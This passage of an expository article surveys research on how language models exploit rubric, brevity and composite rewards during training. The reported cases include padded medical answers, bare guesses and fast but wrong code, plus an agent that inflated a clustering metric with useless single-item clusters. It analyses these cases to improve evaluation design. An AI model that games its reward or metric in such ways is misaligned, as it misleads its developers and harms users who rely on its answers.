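*T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2

properties. Five tools create 15, twenty create 210 and a hundred create 5,050. A developer that builds three metrics per tool would cover all 15 properties at first, then 29% of them and finally 6%. The result depends heavily on how many pairs interact. If only one pair in ten does, the same developer would still cover half the properties with a hundred tools.

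The arithmetic shows that coverage shrinks, but Wang and Huang's main theorem doesn't prove their further conclusion that distortion must grow as a result. That depends on how strongly the developer rewards the few things it can measure. With the numbers from the worked example and equally important properties, the loss compared with the ideal peaks at 5.7%, when the evaluation covers a third of the properties. At 6% coverage it is only 2.4%, because few metrics are left to pull effort away. If the evaluation's total reward weight instead stayed the same as coverage shrank, the loss would keep growing, reaching about 55% at 6% coverage.

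Having a single judge score everything the agent does might avoid the problem, because one score can reward several properties. Wang and Huang argue that one score counts as one measured dimension, however sophisticated the judge. But their own formula gives a reward weight to each property that affects the score, and the agent they describe responds to the weighted total. If the score fell whenever an answer omitted a warning, the assistant would have a reason to include it. A single score would be harder to diagnose than separate ones, though, and the judge might weigh the properties badly.

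Wang and Huang propose a direct test that gives one model different numbers of tools and measures properties its evaluation leaves out. The closest evidence so far comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which finds that tool-using agents exploit their evaluations more often when tasks are harder or involve longer chains of steps. Making the test environment more secure cut exploits by 88% without reducing task success, so some of these problems require fixing the test rather than adding another metric.

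*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, turns the distortion index into a score based on how many test items target each property. The score does not reflect how much each property matters, so it would give the same warning in both versions of the worked example, although an extra metric helps in one and hurts in the other.

### Where the assumptions fail

It is reasonable to assume a fixed amount of effort when answers have a strict length limit, but less so when a model can reason for longer or when training teaches it to read documents more carefully. If adding the clarity metric also raised the assistant's total effort by about 3%, the loss in the second case would disappear.

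Adding up the properties is questionable too, since clear writing can't make up for a fatal omission. If an answer is instead only as good as its weakest property, and effort is divided as in the equal-importance case, the clarity metric lowers the answer's value from 0.82 to 0.67, because fidelity is the weakest property and gets less effort. In the builder's contract, too, doing well on one property can't make up for failing on another, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom's result there is so stark.

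Changing one property often changes others. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited responses to target one criterion and checked which other criteria changed. In one set of expert-written criteria, 53% of those that responses already met and 29% of those they failed overlapped with others in this way. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) maps similar effects between a model's traits. One explanation it considers is that training mainly reinforces a simple feature, such as tone or format, that other tests also reward.

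Training on a measured property can also improve an unmeasured one. If the assistant learns to read the whole leaflet to improve its grounding score, it is more likely to notice the lithium warning. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers reduce the distortion but argue that some will remain unless the overlap is perfect. They are comparing the result with the ideal, though, and a hospital would care more about whether the unmeasured property got better or worse than it was before training. A large enough spillover could improve it.

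An extra metric can also penalise behaviour that another encourages. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model to choose among chemistry tools. When they rewarded it only for including the right tools, it learned to call every tool. Adding a term for precision, which penalises unnecessary calls, brought the average to within 0.1 of the correct 3.15 calls per question and raised a combined measure of correct tool choice from 33 to 95 out of 100. The two terms worked because each discouraged the obvious way to game the other, and because the task had a known set of right answers.

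Harmful spillovers are harder to deal with. An assistant can cover more facts by writing more, which makes its answers less concise even if its effort is unlimited. Wang and Huang's model can't represent this, because in it an unmeasured property gets worse only when it receives too little effort.

### Training against many explicit criteria

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria against which a judge checks a response. For a nurse's question about a painkiller, the criteria might include stating the maximum dose, mentioning kidney function and advising the nurse to consult a pharmacist. Rubrics extend the idea of separate metrics, since each question can have many criteria of its own. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

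They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions, with one run per subject using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one using a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%, so even the weak judge might have looked usable.

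The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Wrongly credited new gains, medicine | Wrongly credited new gains, science |
|---|---|---|
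| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase in wrongly credited gains in medicine. The panel may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as the strong judge's remaining errors, because that judge agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did.

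The judges made three common kinds of mistake. They passed criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of the parts, gave credit for things the answer only implied, and accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which is another reason to doubt that adding similar judges would help.

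Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, with fewer resources, when training had stopped helping. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure's correlations with the panel's scores were 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising to the end.

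Ulurmak and Kurban warn against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. In particular, they separate exploiting a faulty scorer from neglecting qualities that nobody scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' next experiment isolates the second kind. They had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

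The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Property | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, misleading or bloated. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers met more of the presence criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the absence criteria (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

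A property can have many criteria and still not improve, as happened with safety. Disclaimers carried 8.4% of the rubrics' weight, and the model learned to include them, meeting 60% of the disclaimer criteria instead of 26%. Its safety rating still fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at the disclaimer scores would have wrongly reported a large improvement in safety.

These results fit Wang and Huang's prediction about which properties would suffer, but the mechanism looks different. The model nearly tripled the length of its answers, so it didn't have to divide a fixed length among the properties. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The proportion of incorrect claims was not higher, but any one of them could still hurt a nurse who acts on it.

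The judges without the rubric also applied their own definition of quality. Their instructions defined five properties, including conciseness, and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The experiment therefore shows that training on one definition of quality lowered quality under another. The second definition seems closer to what people want from medical advice, but a doctor compiling an exhaustive list of possible diagnoses might prefer the first.

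Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and found smaller changes. Overall quality fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. They note that HealthBench gives more weight to absence criteria, at 22.5%. This could help explain why the judges with and without the rubric disagreed less. It doesn't explain why overall quality fell less, because neither the training nor the judges without the rubric used HealthBench's criteria. The smaller drop in quality more likely comes from the questions.

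HealthBench also shows the limits of some held-out measures. It revealed the problem with the weak judge, because the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain. But the strong judge's model rose on HealthBench and stayed high, even though judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly worse than the untrained model's. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, so they miss much of what the training rubrics miss. To catch this kind of gaming, a held-out measure has to cover what the training metrics leave out.

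The study did not include training on a single overall score, so it can't show whether many criteria resist gaming better or worse than one. It also ran each set-up only once and did not test whether adding criteria for errors or padding would have prevented the decline. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that dividing quality into many explicit criteria doesn't prevent a decline in qualities the criteria omit, even when the judge applies the criteria well.

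### Adding metrics to stop gaming

Developers often respond to gaming by adding a metric for whatever has gone wrong. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at Amazon, where a language model ran experiments on a system that sorts millions of books into clusters and sub-clusters for recommendations. The model changed the system's settings and design to increase *coherence*, a measure of how similar the books in a cluster are.

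The model raised coherence by allowing more clusters. Many of the deeper clusters then contained a single book, which made them perfectly coherent but useless for browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a metric for how usable the clusters were. They also tracked whether each cluster contained only one genre.

The best coherence score rose from 0.348 for the hand-tuned version to 0.735. But in 15 runs with over 150 experiments, the system never met all three of its criteria (coherence, genre purity and median cluster size) at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria inherently conflict and that tuning could not satisfy them all. They turned to a separate processing step outside the model.

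Their conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is limited. The model had one main target and saw the other measures as secondary information, so it did not search as hard for a balance. It also wasted experiments repeating settings that had already failed. Another search, or one with slightly lower targets, might have succeeded.

The added metrics still helped. With coherence alone, the team would have seen the score double and might have released an unusable catalogue. The added metrics prevented one easy way of gaming the score and showed that no version was good enough. They could not determine how much genre purity to give up for larger clusters, and the model never checked whether the targets made sense. People reviewed the results between runs and made both decisions.

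## How metrics are combined into one score

The Amazon team could look at three scores and discuss which mattered most, but a training algorithm such as GRPO needs a single reward for each answer. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much of one property to give up for another. They do this by choosing an *aggregation* rule, which combines several metrics into one score or decision.

Developers usually combine metrics with a weighted sum. This allows *compensation*, where an answer can make up for failing one metric with points from another. Even if a developer defines and scores ten properties separately, the algorithm receives only the total, so the metrics lose much of their separateness.

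### Two answers under eight rules

Suppose a judge checks answers to the nurse's painkiller question against ten criteria in three groups:

- Dosing advice (five criteria): says the drug is permitted, gives the starting dose, gives the current daily limit, warns against lithium, and asks what else the patient takes.
- Background (three criteria): explains how the drug works, how kidney disease affects it, and what side effects it has.
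- Presentation (two criteria): answers the question directly and reads clearly.

A long answer meets every criterion except the lithium warning. A short answer gives complete dosing advice, reads well and explains the effect of kidney disease, but leaves out the rest of the background. The short answer is clearly safer.

| Rule | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with equal weight for each criterion | 0.90 | 0.80 |
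| Sum, with five times the weight on the lithium warning | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Minimum: the lowest group score | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Threshold: at least 75% in every group | Pass | Fail |
| Constraint: the answer must include the lithium warning | Rejected | 0.80 |
| Gating: no credit at all unless the dosing advice is complete | 0 | 0.80 |
| Joint groups: a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 0.50 | 0.70 |

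The long answer does better under four of the eight rules. Two of those four, the minimum and the threshold, are common ways to limit compensation. They fail here because compensation also happens within a group of criteria. Meeting four of the five dosing criteria still gives a score of 80%, whichever one is missing. Taking the minimum over all ten criteria instead would give both answers a score of zero, so training would not favor either one.

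Giving the lithium warning any weight above 2 solves the problem in this case, but the developer would have to know the critical criterion for every question in advance.

A constraint and a gate have much the same effect on a single answer. But a gate applies to each answer separately, while in training developers often apply a constraint to the average over many answers. An assistant could then meet its target by including the warning in 95% of its answers and still omit it from a particular one.

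### Training a medical model on a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how harmful compensation is in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions, most of which had 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met.

They then measured *rubric coverage* and *appropriateness*. Rubric coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is its score on a different set of HealthBench criteria, which practising physicians wrote and which were not used in training. It measures whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

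Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

The researchers could see the cause in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Making both edits could therefore raise an answer's reward by about 6 points.

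Both judges measured a fall in appropriateness, but its size depended heavily on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured a fall of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured only 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure of agreement). When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the medical pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

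### Requiring criteria to hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. The language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else it contains. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts.

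Grouping criteria changes how much a model gains by meeting one more of them. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria. Under a plain sum, meeting the fifth criterion always adds 20% of the group's weight. Under a joint requirement, it adds the group's full weight, but only if the model also meets the other four. If the model meets each of those half the time, independently, it meets all four in one of 16 answers on average. At 90% each, it meets all four about two thirds of the time. The model therefore gains very little by naming one item in a group it otherwise fails, and much more by completing a group that is nearly right.

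The table shows the results for several rewards, averaged over three training runs each.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in joint groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
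| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Putting the original criteria into joint groups, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria recovered almost none of it.

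The overall score's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that separate metrics prevent gaming. The judge read the same checklist but gave the whole answer one mark from 1 to 10, which recovered nearly 40% of the loss, as much as ProRubric did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the overall score reached 47.6 and ProRubric 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. Scoring parts of quality separately can't explain the improvement, because the overall score doesn't do that. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. The judge still had the written criteria, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could do without them.

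Much of the loss remains with ProRubric because it still adds up the groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to qualities missing from the rubrics. One of the new experiments also supports that explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with joint groups. It rose to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with the overall score. These gains are unsurprising because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing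 as the physicians' criteria. They still suggest that both the missing criteria and the way the reward combines criteria contributed to the decline.

The damage also varied by subject. On a common set of four general criteria, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the unchanged criteria or scoring the list as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Naming an item without analysing it earned no credit in science, where a typical criterion requires a specific derivation. The science models' answers instead lost focus because they added substantial but unrequested material.

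A much simpler method, training the model to imitate published example answers, did best on appropriateness. Each example was chosen as the best of six answers by its rubric score. Appropriateness reached 66.3, higher than the untrained model's, and rubric coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six answers puts far less optimisation pressure on a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, which may be why it did less harm. The result may also be partly due to whichever model wrote the example answers. Outside medicine, the method lowered scores on a difficult science test by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

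### When one reward is easier to earn than another

Some of these failures come from criteria that are easy to satisfy without doing the main task. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, isolate this problem in a model with just two rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. A language model can do nothing useful, or it can choose between two behaviours:

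- *Guessing* always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability *η*.
- *Solving* earns both rewards with probability *η*. Otherwise it earns the correctness reward alone with probability *ρ*, and nothing with probability 1 − *ρ*.

A rule *f* is *symmetric* if it treats the two rewards alike, as an unweighted sum does. Under any such rule, the expected reward for guessing exceeds the expected reward for solving by

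(1 − *η*)(1 − *ρ*) × (*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)),

where *f*(1,0) is the score for earning one reward and *f*(0,0) is the score for earning neither. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.9. Solving gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%. But if the developer adds the two rewards, guessing earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01, because guessing never comes away with nothing.

Li and colleagues prove that training then leads the model to guess every time, whatever mixture of behaviours it starts with. The theorem requires that *η* and *ρ* are below 1 and that earning one reward scores more than earning neither. It describes the average update in GRPO, without sampling noise. In one calculation, the model began by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5%. Solving became more common at first, so a developer watching only the early part of the run would have seen steady improvement.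 Guessing then gradually took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem has limited scope. It assumes that the easier reward is available with certainty, and it does not include solving a problem briefly, which is what the developer wants, as a separate behaviour. If a model could reliably solve problems briefly, adding the rewards would give this behaviour a higher score than either guessing or long solutions.

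Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with real models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on difficult mathematics problems and added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. A long, wrong answer always gets zero, so the table shows the reward each rule gives to the other three kinds of answer, along with the trained model's performance. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

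| Rule | Wrong, short | Correct, long | Correct, short | Pass@4 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 | 310 tokens |
| Sum, divided by two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.220 | 9 tokens |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.213 | 9 tokens |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 9 tokens |
| Gating | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.581 | 175 tokens |

Adding the brevity reward cut pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.220, because the model stopped working through problems and wrote a guess of about nine tokens. With gating, where brevity was rewarded only when the answer was correct, the model kept most of its accuracy and its answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

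Even the sum left the model better than before training, when its pass@4 was 0.076. That starting figure is probably too low, since the untrained answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512. In programming, the same model fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350 with a reward for fast code, because it learned to write fast programs that gave wrong answers. With gating, the model reached 0.595, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone. On the mathematics problems, the harm was smaller for a larger model with 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 70.8% with the correctness reward, 57.9% with the sum and 66.3% with gating.

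Giving brevity only a tenth of the weight didn't help because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, which makes a small weight as strong as a large one on hard problems. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight sampled answers are wrong, and two of them are short. Those two get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get zero. After rescaling, each short answer has an advantage of +1.73, exactly what it would have had if brevity carried half the weight.

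Another experiment imitated a loophole in a grader by giving the second reward to negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed accurate when this reward had a weight of 0.1, but a smaller model with the same weight ended up giving negative answers nearly every time.

A constraint didn't work either. Li and colleagues increased the brevity reward until at least half the answers were short. The extra reward vanished within about 20 steps of reaching that target, and training continued on correctness alone, but the model still finished with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222. When the extra reward vanished, the model was probably already producing too few worked solutions for training to reinforce. Li and colleagues did not test the opposite constraint, which would require a minimum level of correctness before rewarding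 brevity.

### Why the minimum failed when joint groups helped

The minimum and ProRubric both require several conditions to hold at once, yet the minimum did as badly as the sum in Li's brevity experiment. The minimum and ProRubric differ mainly in how often a model can meet the requirement when training begins.

Only 0.3% of the answers from Li's untrained model were both correct and short. If training samples eight answers to each problem, about 2% of the groups contain such an answer. In the rest, every answer scores zero and the algorithm learns nothing. A correct solution of 300 tokens also scores zero, so the model isn't rewarded for learning to solve the problem before it learns to shorten the solution. A bare guess, however, was right about 20% of the time, so the model could raise its average reward from 0.003 to about 0.2 by switching to guesses. After that, it had little chance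 of discovering concise solutions. Gating differs from the minimum only in giving a long, correct answer half a point, which rewards the model for solving the problem before it can do so concisely.

ProRubric also provides intermediate steps, because each of its groups earns credit separately. The version with a single group is closer to the minimum and has a mild form of the same problem. About two thirds of its sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, and it had lower rubric coverage than full ProRubric. But the remaining third still had differences in reward that the algorithm could learn from, a share many times larger than in Li's case.

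Results from Llama models support this explanation. These models could already solve about half their problems before training. With the minimum rule, they finished at 55% to 62% accuracy, compared with 77% when trained for correctness alone. Their answers became short but still contained some reasoning. The larger Llama model did equally well with a plain sum, so its starting ability may have mattered more than the rule.

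A developer who uses gating has to decide which metric should be the gate. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its behaviour least, reasoning that a large change often means the model has found a way to game the reward. This method selected correctness in every experiment. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward, and that their approach assumes a single main objective.

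A gate is a metric that a system must pass before its other scores count, so a poorly chosen metric makes a poor gate. If grounding were the gate for a medical assistant, the assistant could refuse every question, pass because a refusal makes no unsupported claims, and still earn credit for clarity and politeness.

### Balancing dimensions and recovering missing ones

In a long rubric, properties with more criteria count for more of the total score, even if no one intended that weighting. Dosing advice makes up half the total in the painkiller checklist because five of the ten criteria are about it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) studied how this affects training. They sorted the criteria for general chat questions into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. They then trained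 Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted total.

The total score kept rising, but communication style stagnated. Because the dimensions overlap, Xia and colleagues used regression to isolate what was distinctive about each one. After this adjustment, both communication style and factual reliability declined. The raw score on conciseness criteria, which made up about a third of the weight of communication style, also fell steadily. The model was meeting criteria elsewhere by listing irrelevant or repetitive material, which made its answers less concise.

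Averaging the five dimension scores with equal weights produced worse results than the usual total. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, the average result late in training was 64.8 with equal weights and 67.4 with the usual total. Dimensions with widely spread scores had dominated the average. For example, if four answers score between 0.90 and 0.96 on grounding but either 0 or 1 on conciseness, their ranking depends almost entirely on conciseness, even though the weights are equal.

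Xia and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each dimension before averaging. If answer *i* scores *r* on dimension *d*, its rescaled score is

(*r*_id − *μ*_d) / *σ*_d,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension among answers to the same question. The algorithm averages these values over the dimensions that the question's rubric covers, so that an answer has to beat its rivals on several dimensions to score well. This raised the Arena-Hard result to 72.5. It also improved results by 3.6 and 9.0 points on two science tests and by 1.9 on HealthBench, where the criteria were more evenly distributed to begin with. On HealthBench, removing criteria at random worked about as well.

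Li's team also tested a method that rescales each reward separately, and it failed as badly as summing them, with a pass@4 of 0.217. This is compatible with Xia's result, because Xia's dimensions were all aspects of a good answer and none was as easy to satisfy as a length limit. Rescaling prevents the dimension with the most criteria or the widest spread from dominating, but it can't stop a model from abandoning a difficult dimension for an easy one.

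Balancing also cannot account for a dimension that has no criteria, and each question's rubric covered only two to five of the dimensions. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues added a reward model's overall preference score. They removed the part of that score that the rubric already explained and treated the remainder as an extra dimension. The Arena-Hard result rose to 79.6.

Most of that gain came from the preference score itself. Training on it alone gave 77.1, compared with 72.5 for the balanced rubric, and adding the two rewards together gave 78.1. As in the ProRubric study, a single overall judgement did at least as well as many separate ones. Arena-Hard may favour this approach because its scores also come from overall comparisons between answers. Xia and colleagues did not test the approach in medicine or science because they lacked suitable preference models.

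Developers can also look for missing criteria before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write bad answers that get full marks and another revise the rubric to catch them. The revised rubrics favoured the better of two answers in 77% of cases, up from 70%.

### Composite leaderboards

Leaderboards often combine benchmark results into one score, usually for people who never see the separate scores. A medical assistant that scores 95 on each of grounding, fidelity and accuracy but 35 on safety has the same average, 80, as one that scores 80 on all four.

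A composite score can also hide disagreement among users. LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that such rankings obscure differences between tasks and tend to reflect how helpful an answer seems, with much weaker checks on its correctness and safety. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which 40% of users dislike all of the top three. The ranking accurately summarizes majority opinion, but those users would be better served by a lower-ranked model.

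*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. *Cardinal* benchmarks combine the tasks' numerical scores, and *ordinal* benchmarks combine only the tasks' rankings of the models. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no ordinal rule can meet a short list of reasonable requirements for every possible set of rankings unless one voter decides everything. One requirement is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on how voters rank a third.

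Suppose a leaderboard ranks assistants by *mean win rate*, the share of tasks on which an assistant beats a rival, averaged over all its rivals. Assistant A beats assistant B on three of five tasks, so A leads with 60% to B's 40%. Then a third assistant, C, is added. It loses to B on every task but beats A on the two tasks where A did worst. A's mean win rate stays at 60%, because it also beats C on three tasks. B's rises to 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C. Adding C, which ranks last, has put B ahead of A even though neither of them changed.

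Zhang and Hardt measured how common such effects are in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They define *diversity* as how much model rankings differ between tasks, and *sensitivity* as how much irrelevant changes alter the overall result. In a cardinal benchmark, an irrelevant change might be measuring a task on a different scale. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The same research group's software package, *BenchBench* (2024), lets evaluators calculate both quantities for their own benchmarks.

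This trade-off is a problem for anyone who follows the earlier advice to choose metrics that measure different things. The more the metrics differ in what they measure, the more their rankings of the models will differ, and the more the overall ranking will depend on arbitrary details of how the developer combines them. Publishing the separate scores avoids this problem but leaves readers to decide what matters most.

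A later paper, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), estimates how easily developers can game each rule by calculating how many of a benchmark's tasks they would have to train a model on to put it at the top. It assumes this training would make the model the best on each of those tasks and leave its other results unchanged. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with results from 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores, 12 if it used median scores, and 22 if it used mean win rate. On another benchmark with 57 subjects, the figures were 16 for average scores and 44.5 for mean win rate.

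Much of the difference probably arises because averaging scores lets a huge gain on one task make up for small deficits on many others, whereas mean win rate counts every win the same, however large. But under mean win rate, adding assistant C changed the winner. A leaderboard that uses this rule to discourage training on the test might therefore need to restrict who can enter, since a developer could submit weak models that beat its main rival on a few tasks. Gordienko and colleagues also cite earlier work on when a benchmark can satisfy the rest of Arrow's requirements, provided that its rule doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings.

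The rule for combining metrics sometimes makes little difference to the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. Six of them come from a judge model, so its scores make up two thirds of the total. The researchers recalculated the ranking with equal weight for the judged and automatic groups, and again with the median of the nine metrics. Each new ranking ordered about 99% of model pairs the same way as the original, and the top five stayed the same.

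Even a stable ranking can exaggerate small differences. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for AI agents and found that when two systems rank close together, comparing them on the same tasks and accounting for uncertainty often doesn't establish which is better. It also found that changing the value assigned to each outcome can change which system a buyer should choose.

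## What developers and models can see of the scoring

Two hospitals could use the same metrics, combined in the same way, yet one could face more gaming because vendors know more about its test. Suppose a hospital plans to test medical assistants on 400 clinical questions, with a judge scoring the answers. A vendor that has the questions can train its assistant on the answers. With only the judge's instructions, it can't do that, but it can look for phrases that the judge overrates. The table compares five arrangements.

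| Arrangement | What it makes harder | What vendors can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions and metrics | Hiding the test's faults from outsiders | Memorise answers and target the judge's weaknesses |
| Publish the metrics but hide the questions | Memorising answers | Target the judge's weaknesses |
| Hide the metrics too | Targeting a known metric | Infer the metrics from the scores they receive |
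| Draw metrics at random from a published list | Concentrating on one or two metrics | Use tricks that work on most of the list |
| Replace questions and metrics regularly | Relying on leaked questions or old tricks | Exploit faults that carry over to the new version |

None of these arrangements adds coverage. If no metric checks for omitted warnings, vendors can neglect them in all five cases.

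### Keeping the weights uncertain

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, two critics of English hospital targets similarly argued for more randomness in how officials assessed the hospitals.

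Ederer and his co-authors study a milder form of secrecy. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows how the employer measures both, but not which one will count for more. For example, a vendor might have ten weeks to improve its assistant. A week spent on grounding raises the grounding score by 2 points, and a week on fidelity raises the fidelity score by 1.8. The hospital pays according to a weighted average of the two gains.

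| Vendor's plan | Equal weights | Grounding counts for 90% | Fidelity counts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks on grounding | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Five weeks on each | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

If the hospital publishes equal weights, the vendor earns the most by ignoring fidelity. Suppose the hospital instead announces that it will toss a coin to decide which score counts for 90%. Ignoring fidelity still earns 10 on average and working on both scores still earns 9.5, but a vendor that ignores fidelity might earn only 2, so one that dislikes risk will work on both.

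If a hospital knew that this vendor found fidelity harder than grounding, it could publish a slightly higher weight for fidelity. But another vendor might find grounding harder. Ederer and colleagues prove that published linear contracts cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if each worker can choose from a menu of them.

The coin toss has a cost, because workers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it. Some published contract is better for the employer if any of these holds:

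- The worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier.
- The worker doesn't dislike risk enough to balance the two tasks.
- The employer doesn't value balance enough.

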